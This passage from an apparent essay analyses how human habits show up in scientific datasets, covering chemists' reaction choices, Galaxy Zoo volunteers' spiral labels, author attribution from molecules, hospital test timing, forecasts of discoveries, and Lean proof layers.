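Most of the 6,700 bits of information about chemists are the same fact repeated. Identifying the 70 popular amines among the 415 takes only about 270 bits. Someone with that list and the two percentages can predict whether the next record will contain a popular amine as well as those percentages allow. The list helps in guessing what a chemist will order from a supplier, but not why the chemist orders it or what would change the chemist's mind.

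Counts can even mislead about the direction of a bias. Jia and colleagues give the example of polyethylene glycol, an additive that helps proteins to crystallise. In the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures, 36 percent of entries report using it. Its success rate is 59 percent, and many proteins will not crystallise with anything else. By this measure researchers use it too little, and Jia and colleagues suspect that they are too keen on novelty. The counts alone might look like evidence of a fad, and a learner trained only on them would probably infer the opposite habit. A learner that also had the success rates could get it right, which illustrates the earlier point that knowing more about nature makes human traces easier to read.

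### Training on human and random choices

Jia and colleagues then trained models on both kinds of data, as in the comparison proposed at the end of the previous section, but they tested the models on crystals, not people. Nobody asked whether a model trained on the students' reactions could predict what a student would try next.

One training set contained 467 of the students' reactions, and the other contained 370 random ones. Both covered the same 37 amines, so that any difference would come from the reaction conditions. The researchers trained several types of model on each set and tested them on predicting the outcomes of 110 new reactions, ten for each of 11 amines in neither set. For both sets, the best model was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a reaction's outcome from the outcomes of the most similar reactions in its training set.

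| | Trained on students' choices | Trained on random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours consulted | 2 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 79% |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Successes recognised, out of 41 | 19 | 35 |
| Failures recognised, out of 69 | 57 | 52 |

AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. AUC is more informative than accuracy here because most of the test reactions failed. A model that always predicted failure would be 63 percent accurate, but its AUC would be 0.5. When a model answers only yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that it predicts correctly. For the model trained on random choices, these shares are 85 and 75 percent, which gives an AUC of 0.80.

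The model trained on random choices did better with fewer reactions because those reactions covered the possible conditions more evenly. The students' choices also kept a model trained on them from learning to use six properties of the amines, such as whether the molecule contains rings. When the researchers obscured these properties, the model trained on random choices got worse, but the one trained on the students' choices did not.

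But the comparison favours the random set in one respect, because the test reactions were random too. On reactions of the kind students would choose, the result might have been closer or even reversed. A follow-up experiment gives some support for this. The researchers ran reactions for which one model predicted success and the other predicted failure. For two amines, each model predicted some successes that the other did not. The model trained on the students' choices was right in 16 of 20 of these reactions, and the model trained on random choices in 12 of 20. For six more amines, only the model trained on random choices made such predictions. It was right in 26 of 60 reactions, including at least one for every amine.

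### Is the model afraid of failure?

Jia and colleagues report that the two best models disagreed on 23 of the 110 test reactions, and that the model trained on the students' choices predicted failure in every one of these cases. The other model was right 16 times. (If the disagreements all ran that way, the supplementary tables imply there were 21, not 23.) They describe the pattern as pessimism and call it consistent with loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. If that were correct, a general fact about human psychology would have passed from the students into a table of reactions, and from there into a model.

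The supplementary tables point to a much duller explanation. The two best models consulted different numbers of neighbours, and this matters a great deal:

| Neighbours consulted | Successes predicted after training on students' choices | Successes predicted after training on random choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 29 |
| 5 | 53 | 52 |

With the same number of neighbours, the two training sets produce almost equally pessimistic models. Ties are common in a model with two neighbours, and the software counted them as failures, which probably explains why that model was pessimistic. The advantage in accuracy also depends on the number of neighbours. Accuracy is 71 percent against 69 with two neighbours, and 79 percent against 51 with five.

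Elsewhere in the paper, Jia and colleagues say that they show a human influence without assigning it a specific psychological or social origin, which is the position their evidence supports. They give the example of symmetric molecules, which chemists might favour because they find symmetry attractive or because symmetric shapes are easier to remember. Either motive could produce the same dataset, so the limit on inferring motives applies to real chemists too.

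Two of the researchers, Joshua Schrier and Alex Norquist, later described the laboratory in *Rolling the dice again*. They write that chemists habitually return to the same reagents and the same narrow range of conditions. For years they had also relied on changing one variable at a time, which makes results easy to interpret but explores very little when there are ten or fifteen variables. Their explanation is believable, but it comes from people who were there, and a system with only the reaction records would not have their testimony.

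The trace therefore belongs at grade 3, since it reveals a group's working habits. The distribution of amine popularity comes closest to grade 4. It follows a power law, in which a few amines are extremely common and most are rare. Jia and colleagues note that this pattern would appear if chemists tended to copy what others had already published. A system that learned that people copy popular choices would have information it could use to influence them. The counts are consistent with copying, but other processes can produce similar curves. The evidence is also narrow, since the counts cover one family of reactions and the data on conditions come from three students in one laboratory.

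Random design removed the students' habit of clustering around a few conditions, but people still chose the reaction, the amines, the quantities of the other ingredients and the standard recipe of 24 hours at 90 °C. The researchers also drew the random pH values from a distribution that peaked at 8, because that was the published value, so a learner could recover the old recipe from the random data. Schrier and Norquist claim only that random choice is better than relying on humans, not that it is the best design.

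### Mirroring the galaxies

Galaxy Zoo volunteers labelled images of galaxies, and they recorded an excess of anticlockwise spirals even when the images were mirrored. Cosmologists generally assume that the universe has no preferred direction, so it mattered to them whether the excess was real. Galaxy Zoo examined spiral direction largely because the physicist Michael Longo had reported an excess of anticlockwise spirals towards one part of the sky in a sample of about 2,800 galaxies.

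The mirror test reverses the approach of the random reactions by changing nature's part in a known way and keeping the people the same. Galaxy Zoo's blog post *In the eye of the beholder?* reports that 52.2 percent of the votes that named a direction were for anticlockwise when the images were unmirrored. If the excess had been real, mirroring should have reduced this to 47.8 percent, but the result was 51.2 percent, which is within the margin of error of no change.

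The test had some flaws. Because of a miscommunication, the team left the original images off the site during the test and had to use black-and-white versions for comparison. More seriously, volunteers could click through to the original survey image, which was not mirrored, and one commented on the blog that he had labelled a galaxy by what he saw there. If enough volunteers did this, a real excess could look like a human preference. But to turn the expected 47.8 percent into 51.2, more than three-quarters of the votes would have had to come from people who looked at the originals, against the instructions on the front page.

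Longo had a different objection. He told *New Scientist* magazine that the team had mirrored only 5 percent of the galaxies, too few to dismiss the excess in the rest. The team replied in another Galaxy Zoo post, titled *New Scientist*, that these were about 50,000 galaxies chosen at random, and that the results varied little when they repeated the analysis on parts of the sample. They were more than 99.7 percent confident that the bias was not due to chance in the sampling. The team is right on this point, because a random sample can be accurate even when it covers a small share of the population, as in opinion polls that ask fewer than 5 percent of voters.

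Even a large sample leaves some uncertainty about the size of the bias. Land and colleagues found an excess of about 3.9 percent in their catalogue, but could conclude only that any real excess was probably below 2.1 percent of the spirals. The volunteers were therefore probably responsible for at least roughly half of the excess.

Land and colleagues also re-examined Longo's galaxies. A survey that covers only part of the sky can't easily distinguish an overall excess of one label from a real excess in one direction of space. Once they allowed for an overall excess, the evidence for Longo's axis largely disappeared. A person's labelling habit can therefore enter the literature as a property of the universe, and a system that learned from such data might represent it as a physical fact.

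### Letting a machine pick the spirals

The mirror test shows that volunteers produced most of the excess, but not how they did. A volunteer in effect makes two decisions about each galaxy: whether it is a spiral with a visible direction, and which direction that is. Hayes and colleagues replaced the volunteers with software for each decision separately. The results below are for galaxies that scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 (no visible spiral) to 1.

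| Who picked the spirals | Who judged the direction | Anticlockwise | Clockwise | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Volunteers | 25,625 | 24,572 | 4.7 |
| Volunteers | Software | 25,417 | 24,780 | 2.8 |
| Software | Volunteers | 19,829 | 19,743 | 0.4 |
| Software | Software | 19,800 | 19,772 | 0.1 |

The excess shrinks when software judges the direction, and nearly disappears when software picks the spirals, even if volunteers still judge the direction. Hayes and colleagues also found that volunteers almost never disagreed about which way a galaxy turned, but did disagree about whether it was a spiral, an elliptical galaxy or a disc seen from the side. In these doubtful cases, they were slightly more likely to call a galaxy a spiral if it turned anticlockwise.

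The cause of the excess is still unclear. Kate, a member of the team, commented on the blog post that she was fairly sure the website caused it, because the anticlockwise button was in the middle. Her colleague Chris disagreed because Longo had found a similar excess without using the site. The other main possible cause is human vision. Land and colleagues mention an optical illusion in which people see clockwise motion for longer than anticlockwise, although it is far from obvious how that would produce the excess.

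If the button is the cause, the trace contains a small fact about influencing people, namely that moving an option to the middle gets it a few percent more clicks. That would be grade 4. But a catalogue of galaxies doesn't include the website's layout, so a learner would see the excess without knowing where the button was. Grade 3 still seems right for the labels themselves, which show a shared habit of judgement among tens of thousands of people.

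### Claims of a real excess since 2020

Some researchers still argue that the universe has a preferred direction. *Multipole alignment in the large-scale distribution of spin direction of spiral galaxies* (2020) reports a pattern across the sky at more than six standard deviations. Shamir (2022), in *Asymmetry in galaxy spin directions*, reported an axis in a survey of 739,286 galaxies. Shamir (2025), in *The distribution of galaxy rotation in JWST Advanced Deep Extragalactic Survey*, counted 158 clockwise and 105 anticlockwise galaxies in a small patch of sky. If directions are random, the probability of such a split is about 0.0007. A preference among volunteers can't explain the 2025 results, because software judged the directions and its results reversed exactly when Shamir mirrored the image.

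Other researchers could not confirm these patterns. Patel and Desmond (2024), in *No evidence for anisotropy in galaxy spin directions*, analysed seven public catalogues, including Longo's and several of Shamir's. They used the labels as given and found no significant pattern across the sky in any catalogue. They did find a slight overall preference for one label in three catalogues, which they think may come from the labelling. Stiskalek and Desmond (2024), in *Symmetry in Hyper Suprime-Cam galaxy spin directions*, found nothing significant in another survey where Shamir had reported an axis.

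Shamir replies that Patel and Desmond's method reports randomness even when he adds an artificial asymmetry to the data. But Patel and Desmond had tested the method on 300 simulated datasets with a known asymmetry, and it recovered the right values.

Work from 2026 gives the claims little support. *Problems of cosmology on small scales of the Universe* (2026) mentions weak signs of a pattern among distant spirals, but finds that the spins of 27 large nearby galaxies point in largely chaotic directions. *Filament-Arm Node Systems (FANS)* (2026) finds no significant preferred handedness in the filaments of the cosmic web, which are much larger structures. Shamir's patch of 263 galaxies remains unexplained, but it covers a very small part of the sky.

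A real excess would hardly change the conclusion about the volunteers. Shamir points out that mirroring lowered the share of anticlockwise votes in Galaxy Zoo by 1.5 percent and raised the clockwise share by 2.2 percent, as a small real excess would. If the published errors are independent, the two shifts together amount to only about 1.5 standard deviations. Even if the shifts are not due to chance, only about a fifth of the excess would be real, and the rest would come from the volunteers.

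He also objects that Hayes and colleagues removed the signal by not giving their selection software the measurements that correlate with direction. But software that can't detect direction picks clockwise and anticlockwise spirals at the same rate, so it would remove only an excess caused by the selection and leave a real one in the sample.

### What the machine learned from the volunteers

The selection software also depended on human judgement. Hayes and colleagues first looked for measurements that could not be used to predict direction, and 45 models trained on these measurements did no better than chance. They then trained software on the same measurements to predict how many volunteers would call a galaxy a spiral. The software therefore learned what a spiral is from the volunteers, and machine selection removed only the part of their judgement that depended on direction. If people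 are also too ready to see spirals in bright galaxies, for example, the software could have learned that bias too.

It was also worse at predicting the votes than software that kept everything. Its typical error was 0.137, compared with 0.07 for the winner of a public contest to predict Galaxy Zoo votes. Hayes and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the winner had made no effort to remove human bias. Training a model only to match the labels rewards it for learning the labellers' habits along with the galaxies. The contest's target was the labels, so the winning program was a human model by the definition used here, although it could predict only which button people would press when they looked at a galaxy.

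## Statistical studies of existing databases

Experiments such as the random reactions and the mirrored galaxies are rare, because somebody has to run the reactions or mirror the images. Most of the evidence on traces comes from researchers who use existing databases unchanged. They train a model or fit a regression (a formula that relates one quantity to several others) and see what it can predict.

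Some of these studies predict the producer from the record, for example the chemist from the molecule. Others predict an outcome from what the producer did, for example a patient's survival from the hour at which a doctor ordered a blood test. Both kinds can use hundreds of thousands of records, whereas Jia and colleagues had a few hundred reactions. But nobody assigned chemists to molecules or doctors to patients at random, so it is much harder to tell where a pattern comes from.

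### Guessing the chemist from the molecule

An experienced chemist once glanced at a panel of compounds and said "that's a Stuart Schreiber molecule". *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, 2025) tests whether a model can also recognize whose molecule it is. Blevins and Quigley linked the molecules in ChEMBL to the authors who reported them, and kept the 1,815 authors with more than 30 publications and more than 600 molecules each.

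Each molecule was described by a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 ones and zeros that records which small groups of neighbouring atoms it contains. A classifier received only the fingerprint and gave a probability for each of the 1,815 authors.

Chemists often publish dozens of variants of one core structure. With a random split, some variants would land in the training set and others in the test set, and the classifier would only have to match them up. Blevins and Quigley therefore used a scaffold split, which keeps all molecules with the same core on the same side. The classifier still did well:

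| | Classifier | Dummy model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct author ranked first | 27% | 0.03% |
| Correct author in the top five | 60% | 0.15% |
| Correct author in the top ten | 68% | 0.33% |

The dummy model ignores the molecule and uses only how often each author appears. It is a poor baseline, since five names picked at random would include a correct one at least 0.28 percent of the time. The true chance level is higher because a guess counts as correct if it names any of a paper's authors, but these effects are far too small to explain the 60 percent figure.

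The result also converts into bits of usable information. Blevins and Quigley report the log-loss, a penalty that grows as a model gives the true author a lower probability. It was 7.53 for the dummy and 3.66 for the classifier. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the difference is

(7.53 − 3.66) ÷ ln 2 ≈ 5.6 bits

Identifying one of 1,815 equally likely authors takes about 10.8 bits, so the fingerprint gives this classifier roughly half the information it would need. The figure is approximate because many papers have several authors.

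The classifier recognised some authors easily and others hardly at all. The most distinctive was Carrie Haskell-Luevano, who makes large ring-shaped molecules that bind to melanocortin receptors. The classifier ranked her first for 75.5 percent of her held-out molecules. The figure for Brian Blagg, who makes inhibitors of a protein called Hsp90, was 68.1 percent. Blevins and Quigley call what the classifier detected "chemist style", but in both cases it looks a lot like a research programme. Someone who spends a career on one family of receptors will make molecules that fit those receptors, whatever their personal taste.

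"Author" is also an imprecise label. Blevins and Quigley identified people by surname and initials, so two chemists called W. Liu would count as one author. Many people listed on a chemistry paper, such as biologists, designed none of its molecules. Blevins and Quigley therefore treat an author as a stand-in for a laboratory or its leader.

One of their plots seems to conflict with the result. By a standard measure of the difference between fingerprints, pairs of molecules by the same author are barely more alike than pairs by different authors. Owl Posting's *The ML drug discovery startup trying really, really hard to not cheat*, an essay on the company Blevins and Quigley founded, takes this to mean that the signal is more than chemists making similar-looking molecules.

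A simpler explanation is that most pairs of molecules from a chemist's career of thirty or more papers have little in common, and these pairs dominate the plot. The classifier, however, needs only a few closely related molecules in its training set, or a few characteristic fragments. Still, anyone who had seen only the plot would have concluded that molecules carry hardly any trace of the chemists who made them.

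### Predicting activity from the author

Blevins and Quigley then tested whether the author signal helps to predict what a molecule does. Their second model predicted whether a molecule was active against a given protein. They counted a molecule as active if its potency was at least 6 on the logarithmic scale (1 micromolar or less). The model received an identifier for the protein and the 1,815 author probabilities from the first model, but not the fingerprint. For comparison, they trained the same type of model on other inputs. They used about 300,000 training examples and 80,000 held-out ones, and repeated everything over five scaffold splits.

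| What the model received | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guesses) | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| Protein and molecular weight | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Protein and author probabilities | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Protein and fingerprint | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Protein, author probabilities and fingerprint | 0.658 | 0.415 |

Average precision measures how well a model concentrates the active molecules at the top of its list. Random guessing scores about 0.25 because about a quarter of the examples are active.

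The author probabilities did practically as well as the fingerprint on AUC. Owl Posting explains how this could happen. A model that recognises the author can infer what the author was trying to make, and therefore which protein the molecule was meant to target. If a molecule resembles Haskell-Luevano's work and the protein is a melanocortin receptor, the model can guess "active" and will probably be right, without using any information about how the two bind. The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading cues from his questioners.

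The problem with this argument is that the author probabilities are computed from the fingerprint and preserve much of it. They measure how closely a molecule resembles each of 1,815 bodies of work, which is itself a decent chemical description. Blevins and Quigley trained simple models to reconstruct individual fingerprint bits from the author probabilities alone, and the median AUC was around 0.9. So the inputs to the model that supposedly used no structural information still indicated fairly well which fragments a molecule contained.

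Blevins and Quigley interpret the 0.9 as a sign that published molecules occupy a narrow region defined by chemists' habits. It is equally consistent with a model that predicts activity from chemical structure, using a compressed fingerprint. The paper lacks two controls that would help distinguish these explanations. The first is to supply the true authors instead of the predicted ones, so that structural information can't leak in through the predictions. The second is to replace the authors with 1,815 groups of similar molecules from mixed laboratories. If those groups predicted activity equally well, authorship would explain little of the result.

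The fingerprint model is also a weak baseline. Its AUC of 0.656 is not far above guessing, and a stronger model of structure might have done much better than the author-based model. Both scores are also slightly inflated, because Blevins and Quigley used the same held-out data to decide when to stop training and to report the results.

Their company, Leash Bio, trains models on its own measurements instead of the published literature, so it benefits from doubts about public data. But its own results suggest that the shortcut explains only part of how well models predict. According to Owl Posting, Leash's model Hermes learned from molecules that the company makes by combining building blocks in bulk, with no chemist designing each one. On a test set drawn from ChEMBL, Hermes scored 0.703, against 0.755 for Boltz-2, a leading model whose training included ChEMBL data. Hermes could not have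 learned from ChEMBL which chemists succeed against which proteins, so much of that test can be predicted without that information.

Removing chemists' influence from the data doesn't guarantee that a model learns chemistry either. Leash published data on 133 million of its molecules, tested against three proteins, and invited anyone to predict which would bind. The winning entry did about as well as chance on molecules from an unfamiliar library. People still chose the building blocks and the proteins, so Owl Posting goes too far in claiming that human intent "simply isn't present" in data of this kind.

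### Holding out whole laboratories

Blevins and Quigley recommend author-disjoint splits, in which no author has molecules in both the training set and the test set. A model that had relied on recognising authors would then lose its advantage. They don't report results on such a split, but other researchers have tried something close to it.

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (Klamt, Nejdl and Tang, 2026) studied PROTACs, molecules that make a cell destroy a chosen protein. For 36 proteins, the data came from at least three publications each. With a random split, the model's AUC was 0.802. The AUC fell to 0.678 when the test publication was not in the training data but the protein was, and to 0.653 when neither was. Training on other data from the same publication therefore raised the AUC about five times as much as training on data about the same protein.

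A new paper usually brings new molecules, a new laboratory and a new way of measuring, so these have to be considered before attributing the fall to an author shortcut. Klamt and colleagues attribute it mostly to the measurements, and they have some direct evidence. When two papers reported the same compound, the values differed by a median factor of 3.7, although this rests on only 28 comparisons. Their split can't separate the effect of the measurements from the effects of unfamiliar molecules or missing author cues.

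The same problem affects *Can phenotypic activity be predicted without experimental readouts?* (2026), which holds out entire laboratories from JUMP-CP, a large collection of data on how compounds affect cells. The laboratories also differ in their compounds, their conditions and how often a compound is active, and the paper acknowledges that its split tests all these differences at once. An author-disjoint split is therefore a good test of whether a model will work on somebody else's molecules, but a poor way to find out why a model fails.

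Recognising the assay, the particular test that produced a measurement, is an even cruder shortcut than recognising the chemist. *Assay-Based Machine Learning* (2025) reports that ChEMBL's data cluster by assay. Predicting the assay's average for every compound in it works surprisingly well. A learner that can work out which assay a record came from can therefore guess the result fairly well without any information about the compound.

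### The same test on materials

The author signal would matter less for a system trained on all of science if it occurred only in drug chemistry. In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) looked for it in five materials datasets. For each dataset, he trained a model to predict the authors, journal and year of publication from a chemical description of the material. He then used a second model to predict the material's properties from those predicted publication details alone.

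The first step worked in every dataset, to varying degrees. For porous crystals called metal–organic frameworks, for example, the model could place the year of publication to within about two years on average. The second step gave mixed results:

| Dataset | Property | Model using predicted publication details |
|---|---|---|
| Metal–organic frameworks | Among the 10% most heat-stable | Accuracy 0.901, against 0.923 from chemistry |
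| Perovskite solar cells | Among the 10% most efficient | Accuracy 0.900, against 0.899 from chemistry |
| Metal–organic frameworks | Survives removal of solvent | Accuracy 0.655, better than baseline but worse than chemistry |
| Light-emitting molecules | Colour of the emitted light | Between baseline and chemistry |
| Batteries | Capacity | No better than always guessing the average |

The two most striking results are the least informative, because a model could easily beat their baseline without having learned anything. Only a tenth of the materials belong to the top 10 percent, so a model that always predicts "no" is right about 90 percent of the time. Jablonka's baseline guessed at random in the right proportions, which gives an accuracy of only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Jablonka also notes that for heat stability the effect shrinks or disappears under other measures.

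The results for solvent removal and light emission are less dramatic but more convincing. For light emission, Jablonka also tested the true publication details and got about the same error as with the predicted ones. This control, which the ChEMBL study lacks, shows that the details can help even when no structural information accompanies them. But he split the data at random, so molecules from one paper could appear in both the training and test sets. A model given the authors, journal and year can often identify the paper a molecule came from and predict a colour typical of that paper.

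The battery result shows that data about materials can carry a trace of the people who published it without that trace being a shortcut for predicting the materials' properties. The model could predict something about who had published a battery material and when, but this information did not help predict the material's capacity.

*AI for Drug Discovery Models Often Do Not Learn as Expected*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that researchers should routinely test misaligned baselines, which are models built to rely on the wrong information, such as scrambled inputs or a simple rule of thumb. An author-only model is one example. If a misaligned baseline performs about as well as a serious model, the paper argues, the serious model is not learning the biology it was designed to learn.

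That last step is too strong. A competitive baseline shows that a model can score well on the benchmark by using a shortcut instead of chemistry, but it doesn't show that a given model does so. To find out, researchers have to test the model where chemistry and the shortcut lead to different predictions, for instance on a molecule in Blagg's style aimed at a protein that Blagg never studied.

The weaker conclusion is enough to raise concern about STEM AI. If recognising which laboratory produced the data lowers a model's error on a purely chemical question, ordinary training will reward the model for doing so, even if nobody intended it to learn about chemists.

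### When doctors order a blood test

Hospital records show more directly what the people who produce the data do, because they contain the time of each decision as well as the measurement. In their Boston study, Agniel and colleagues examined 272 kinds of laboratory test. They first considered only whether a doctor had ordered each test, ignoring its result and timing. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that the presence of an order was associated with survival three years later for 233 of the tests.

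For 211 of the tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die. Doctors order most tests when they suspect that something is wrong. The 22 tests associated with better survival included cholesterol and prostate screening, which doctors at these hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

The white blood cell count shows what timing adds. A normal result is good news on average, and 94.3 percent of patients with one were alive three years later, compared with 86.7 percent of those with a low count and 87.9 percent of those with a high one. But the circumstances of the order can reverse this:

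| White blood cell count | Alive after three years |
|---|---|
| Normal, tested at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Low, tested at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| High, tested at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Low, at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| High, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Agniel and colleagues explain that at 4 am doctors generally see only sick patients. The hour at which a patient is seen therefore reflects part of a clinician's judgement, which rests on examining the patient, hearing the complaint and having seen many similar cases. Little of that appears elsewhere in the record in a form a computer can use.

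Timing predicted better than the result for 118 of 174 tests in models that used two consecutive tests of the same kind. These models also included the interval between the tests, which was often the most informative variable. With only one test, timing and result were nearly even. The best single predictor was the hour or the day of the week for 118 of 248 tests (the repeated 118 is a coincidence), and the result or its "abnormal" flag for 126. A doctor's decision to repeat a test within hours seems to reveal more worry than the decision to order it in the first place.

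Some of what looks like judgement may have other causes. Tests in the small hours are much more common among patients already staying in hospital, and Agniel and colleagues found that this explained part, but not all, of the effect. Some blood values also rise and fall over the day for biological reasons. The researchers conclude that more research is needed to separate the biology from the workings of the hospital, and that their models might not work at another hospital, where routines differ.

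A system trained on these records would learn that a repeat test within a day is associated with a poor outlook. It could store this as a fact about patients without representing doctors at all. But the system can also use the association in reverse, predicting from a patient's severe illness that another test will be ordered soon. By the definition used here, that is a small human model. Developers would hesitate to remove it, unlike a stray unit error, because the doctor's worry is real information about the patient's health.

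### Who gets measured and what goes unrecorded

Doctors' habits also determine how much data exists about each person. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Anaesthetists rate every patient's health before an operation on a standard scale, from class 1 (healthy) to class 4 (gravely ill). In a regression for count data, patients in class 4 had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as patients in class 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many.

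Medical researchers often drop patients with too little data and so end up studying the sick, who have more entries in their records. The number of entries therefore gives a learner information before it reads any of them. As with hERG in ChEMBL, the quantity of data shows where people were worried.

Gaps can have more personal causes. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies*, a qualitative study, traced how information gets from clinics to researchers through data specialists and public health departments. It found that some clinicians were uncomfortable asking patients with HIV about their social circumstances, and that clinicians differed in how they recorded the answers. Discomfort is the kind of fact about people that STEM AI is meant to keep from a system. In the database, though, it would appear as an empty field, which would look the same if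 the clinician had been busy or the form had no box for the answer. The researchers learned about the discomfort by studying the people and their work, and could not have learned about it from a regression on the blanks.

### Predicting what scientists will find

*Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) predicts what producers of data will do next, whereas the studies so far recover what they have already done. Its model is meant to identify materials that scientists will later report as having a useful property, such as ferroelectricity, a kind of electric polarisation used in sensors.

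The method starts from a network that links every paper to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentions. The model takes random walks through the network. A walk that starts at "ferroelectricity" goes to a random paper on the subject, then to one of that paper's authors or materials, then to another paper with that author or material, and so on. The materials these walks often reach are the ones that researchers in the field are likely to come across. For example, someone who has worked with lead titanate and starts to study ferroelectricity would naturally check whether lead titanate has the property.

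Sourati and Evans then removed the authors from the recorded walks and trained a second model on what remained. This model placed materials and properties that often occurred together close to each other. They took the 50 materials closest to a property as the predictions for that property. For comparison, they used an earlier model trained on the text of abstracts without any information about authors.

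One study used 1.5 million articles to predict discoveries about three energy-related properties, using data only up to 2001, and checked the predictions against discoveries up to 2018. The model that included information about authors was right about twice as often as the one trained on text alone. For new uses of existing drugs against 100 diseases, its advantage was 43 percent.

The paper's headline figure of up to 400 percent comes from its COVID-19 results. Of the drugs that the two versions of the model picked at the start of 2020, 36 and 38 percent had entered a clinical trial for COVID-19 by the end of the year, compared with 10 percent for the text model. Those rates are 3.6 and 3.8 times the text model's, an increase of 260 to 280 percent. More importantly, a drug counted as a success if somebody started a trial of it, whether or not it worked, so the model was predicting which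 drugs people would think worth testing.

One of its picks was the hormone progesterone, which had few direct links to coronaviruses in the earlier literature. The random walks reached it through papers on virology, sex differences, and the female reproductive system. Researchers who later started trials of progesterone gave similar reasoning, noting that men were dying of COVID-19 at a higher rate than women.

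The model also predicted who would make the discoveries. Of the 50 authors it ranked highest for ferroelectric materials, on average 40 percent published such a discovery within a year. The figure was also 40 percent for thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity, and 20 percent for solar-cell materials.

These are the most impressive predictions of human behaviour in this section, but Sourati and Evans included paper authors' names in their model's input. A developer could avoid this by deleting the names. Sourati and Evans came close to testing this with a version whose walks pass only through materials and properties. That version still did much better than the text model, and for some properties it rivalled the version with authors. However, it did well only where the literature was already large, and the names helped most when research on a topic was sparse.

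So deleting names would weaken such forecasts without preventing them. It also might not fully remove the authors, because Blevins and Quigley could often identify them from a molecule's structure. A system without names could still learn that certain molecules belong together and that more of the same kind tend to follow. Nobody seems to have combined the two methods, and doing so would lose a good deal of information, because the classifier ranks the right author first only 27 percent of the time.

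Scientists discover a property in a material only if the material has it and they look for it, so a forecast of discoveries depends on both. Sourati and Evans partly separated the two by adding a parameter that makes the model favour or avoid materials within easy reach of a field's researchers. They scored the model's suggestions with physical calculations or, for diseases, with data on how proteins interact. As the model avoided these materials more strongly, the share of its suggestions that scientists went on to publish fell quickly, while the scores stayed high for longer. For some properties, the scores rose above those of real discoveries. If scientists chose materials only by how promising they were, the share published and the scores should have fallen together.

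This is good evidence that attention in science depends on something besides merit. Sourati and Evans connect it to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge things by how easily they come to mind. That may be right, but familiar materials are also cheaper to work with, easier to get funding for and better suited to the equipment a laboratory already owns. We can't tell from the network whether researchers chose familiar materials because they didn't think of others or because those materials were more practical to study.

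### What prediction leaves out

On the four-grade scale, the studies get about as far as the controlled experiments did:

| Study | What it recovered about people | Grade | What else could explain the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blevins and Quigley | Which laboratory or project a molecule came from | 2, and a little of 3 | The protein dictates the structure, whoever the chemist is |
| Jablonka | Likely authors, journal and year | 2 | Records from one paper on both sides of the split |
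| Agniel and colleagues | When doctors are worried | 3 | Hospital routines and daily rhythms in the body |
| Rusanov and colleagues | Whom doctors measure most | 3 | Treatment that requires regular tests |
| Sourati and Evans | Where scientists will look next | 3 | Similar materials really do share properties |

None of them reaches grade 4, although none looked for it by testing a trained model on human judgements from outside its field.

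The alternatives in the last column are hard to rule out because the data don't separate the people from the things they study. Haskell-Luevano's molecules always appear with the melanocortin receptors, so no amount of this data can show what she would make for a different protein, or what another chemist would make for these receptors. An experiment could, for example by giving ten laboratories the same protein and checking whether their molecules still differ.

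A system that has only the records is in the same position as the statisticians. It can predict well as long as the patterns in the records hold, but it may fail badly when something changes. Suppose the Boston hospitals began to draw everyone's blood at 4 am. A system that had learned to associate the hour with death would judge every patient to be dying, while a system that understood why doctors order blood tests at night would not. Influencing people depends on understanding the reasons for their behavior, because it means changing something in their situation and knowing how they will react.

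## Human conventions in libraries of formal proofs

Human choices should be easiest to separate from the subject matter in formal proofs. In chemistry the two are mixed, since chemists favour some amines partly because those amines work. But when a computer has checked every step of a proof, anything in it that logic doesn't require must come from the people who wrote it or from their software.

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs. The user states a theorem in a formal language and writes a proof, and the program rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from a small set of rules. Such programs have existed since the late 1960s (Kontorovich, 2025, *The Shape of Math To Come*). Lean, one of the most recent, is spreading fast among research mathematicians, although Leonardo de Moura developed it to certify that software is free of bugs. Hundreds of people have contributed to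 Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

### One theorem, layer by layer

To explain how Lean works, Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, uses a very small theorem about whole numbers. Here is an adapted version in the style of a Mathlib file, with an invented author:

```
/- Authors: Jane Doe -/
/-- If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x is at most one more than z. -/
theorem le_succ_of_le_of_le (x y z : Nat) (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) :
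    x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have hxz : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans hxy hyz
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hxz
```

Everything after "by" is the proof script, a list of commands called tactics. The first, "have", proves an intermediate claim, x ≤ z. The second, "exact", uses that claim to finish the proof.

Lean turns the script into a proof term, a single expression that refers to every earlier result the proof uses. The kernel, a small trusted part of Lean, checks the term and ignores the script. Without the details that Lean fills in by itself, the term is:

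```
fun x y z hxy hyz =>
  (fun hxz => Nat.le_succ_of_le hxz) (Nat.le_trans hxy hyz)
```

The first bracket is a function that turns any proof of x ≤ z into a proof of the theorem, and the second bracket is a proof of x ≤ z.

| Layer | What logic requires | What people chose | What remains without names and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author line and comment | Nothing | Everything | Nothing |
| Name | Nothing | Everything | Nothing |
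| Statement | It must be provable | Which fact to state, and in what form | The fact and its form |
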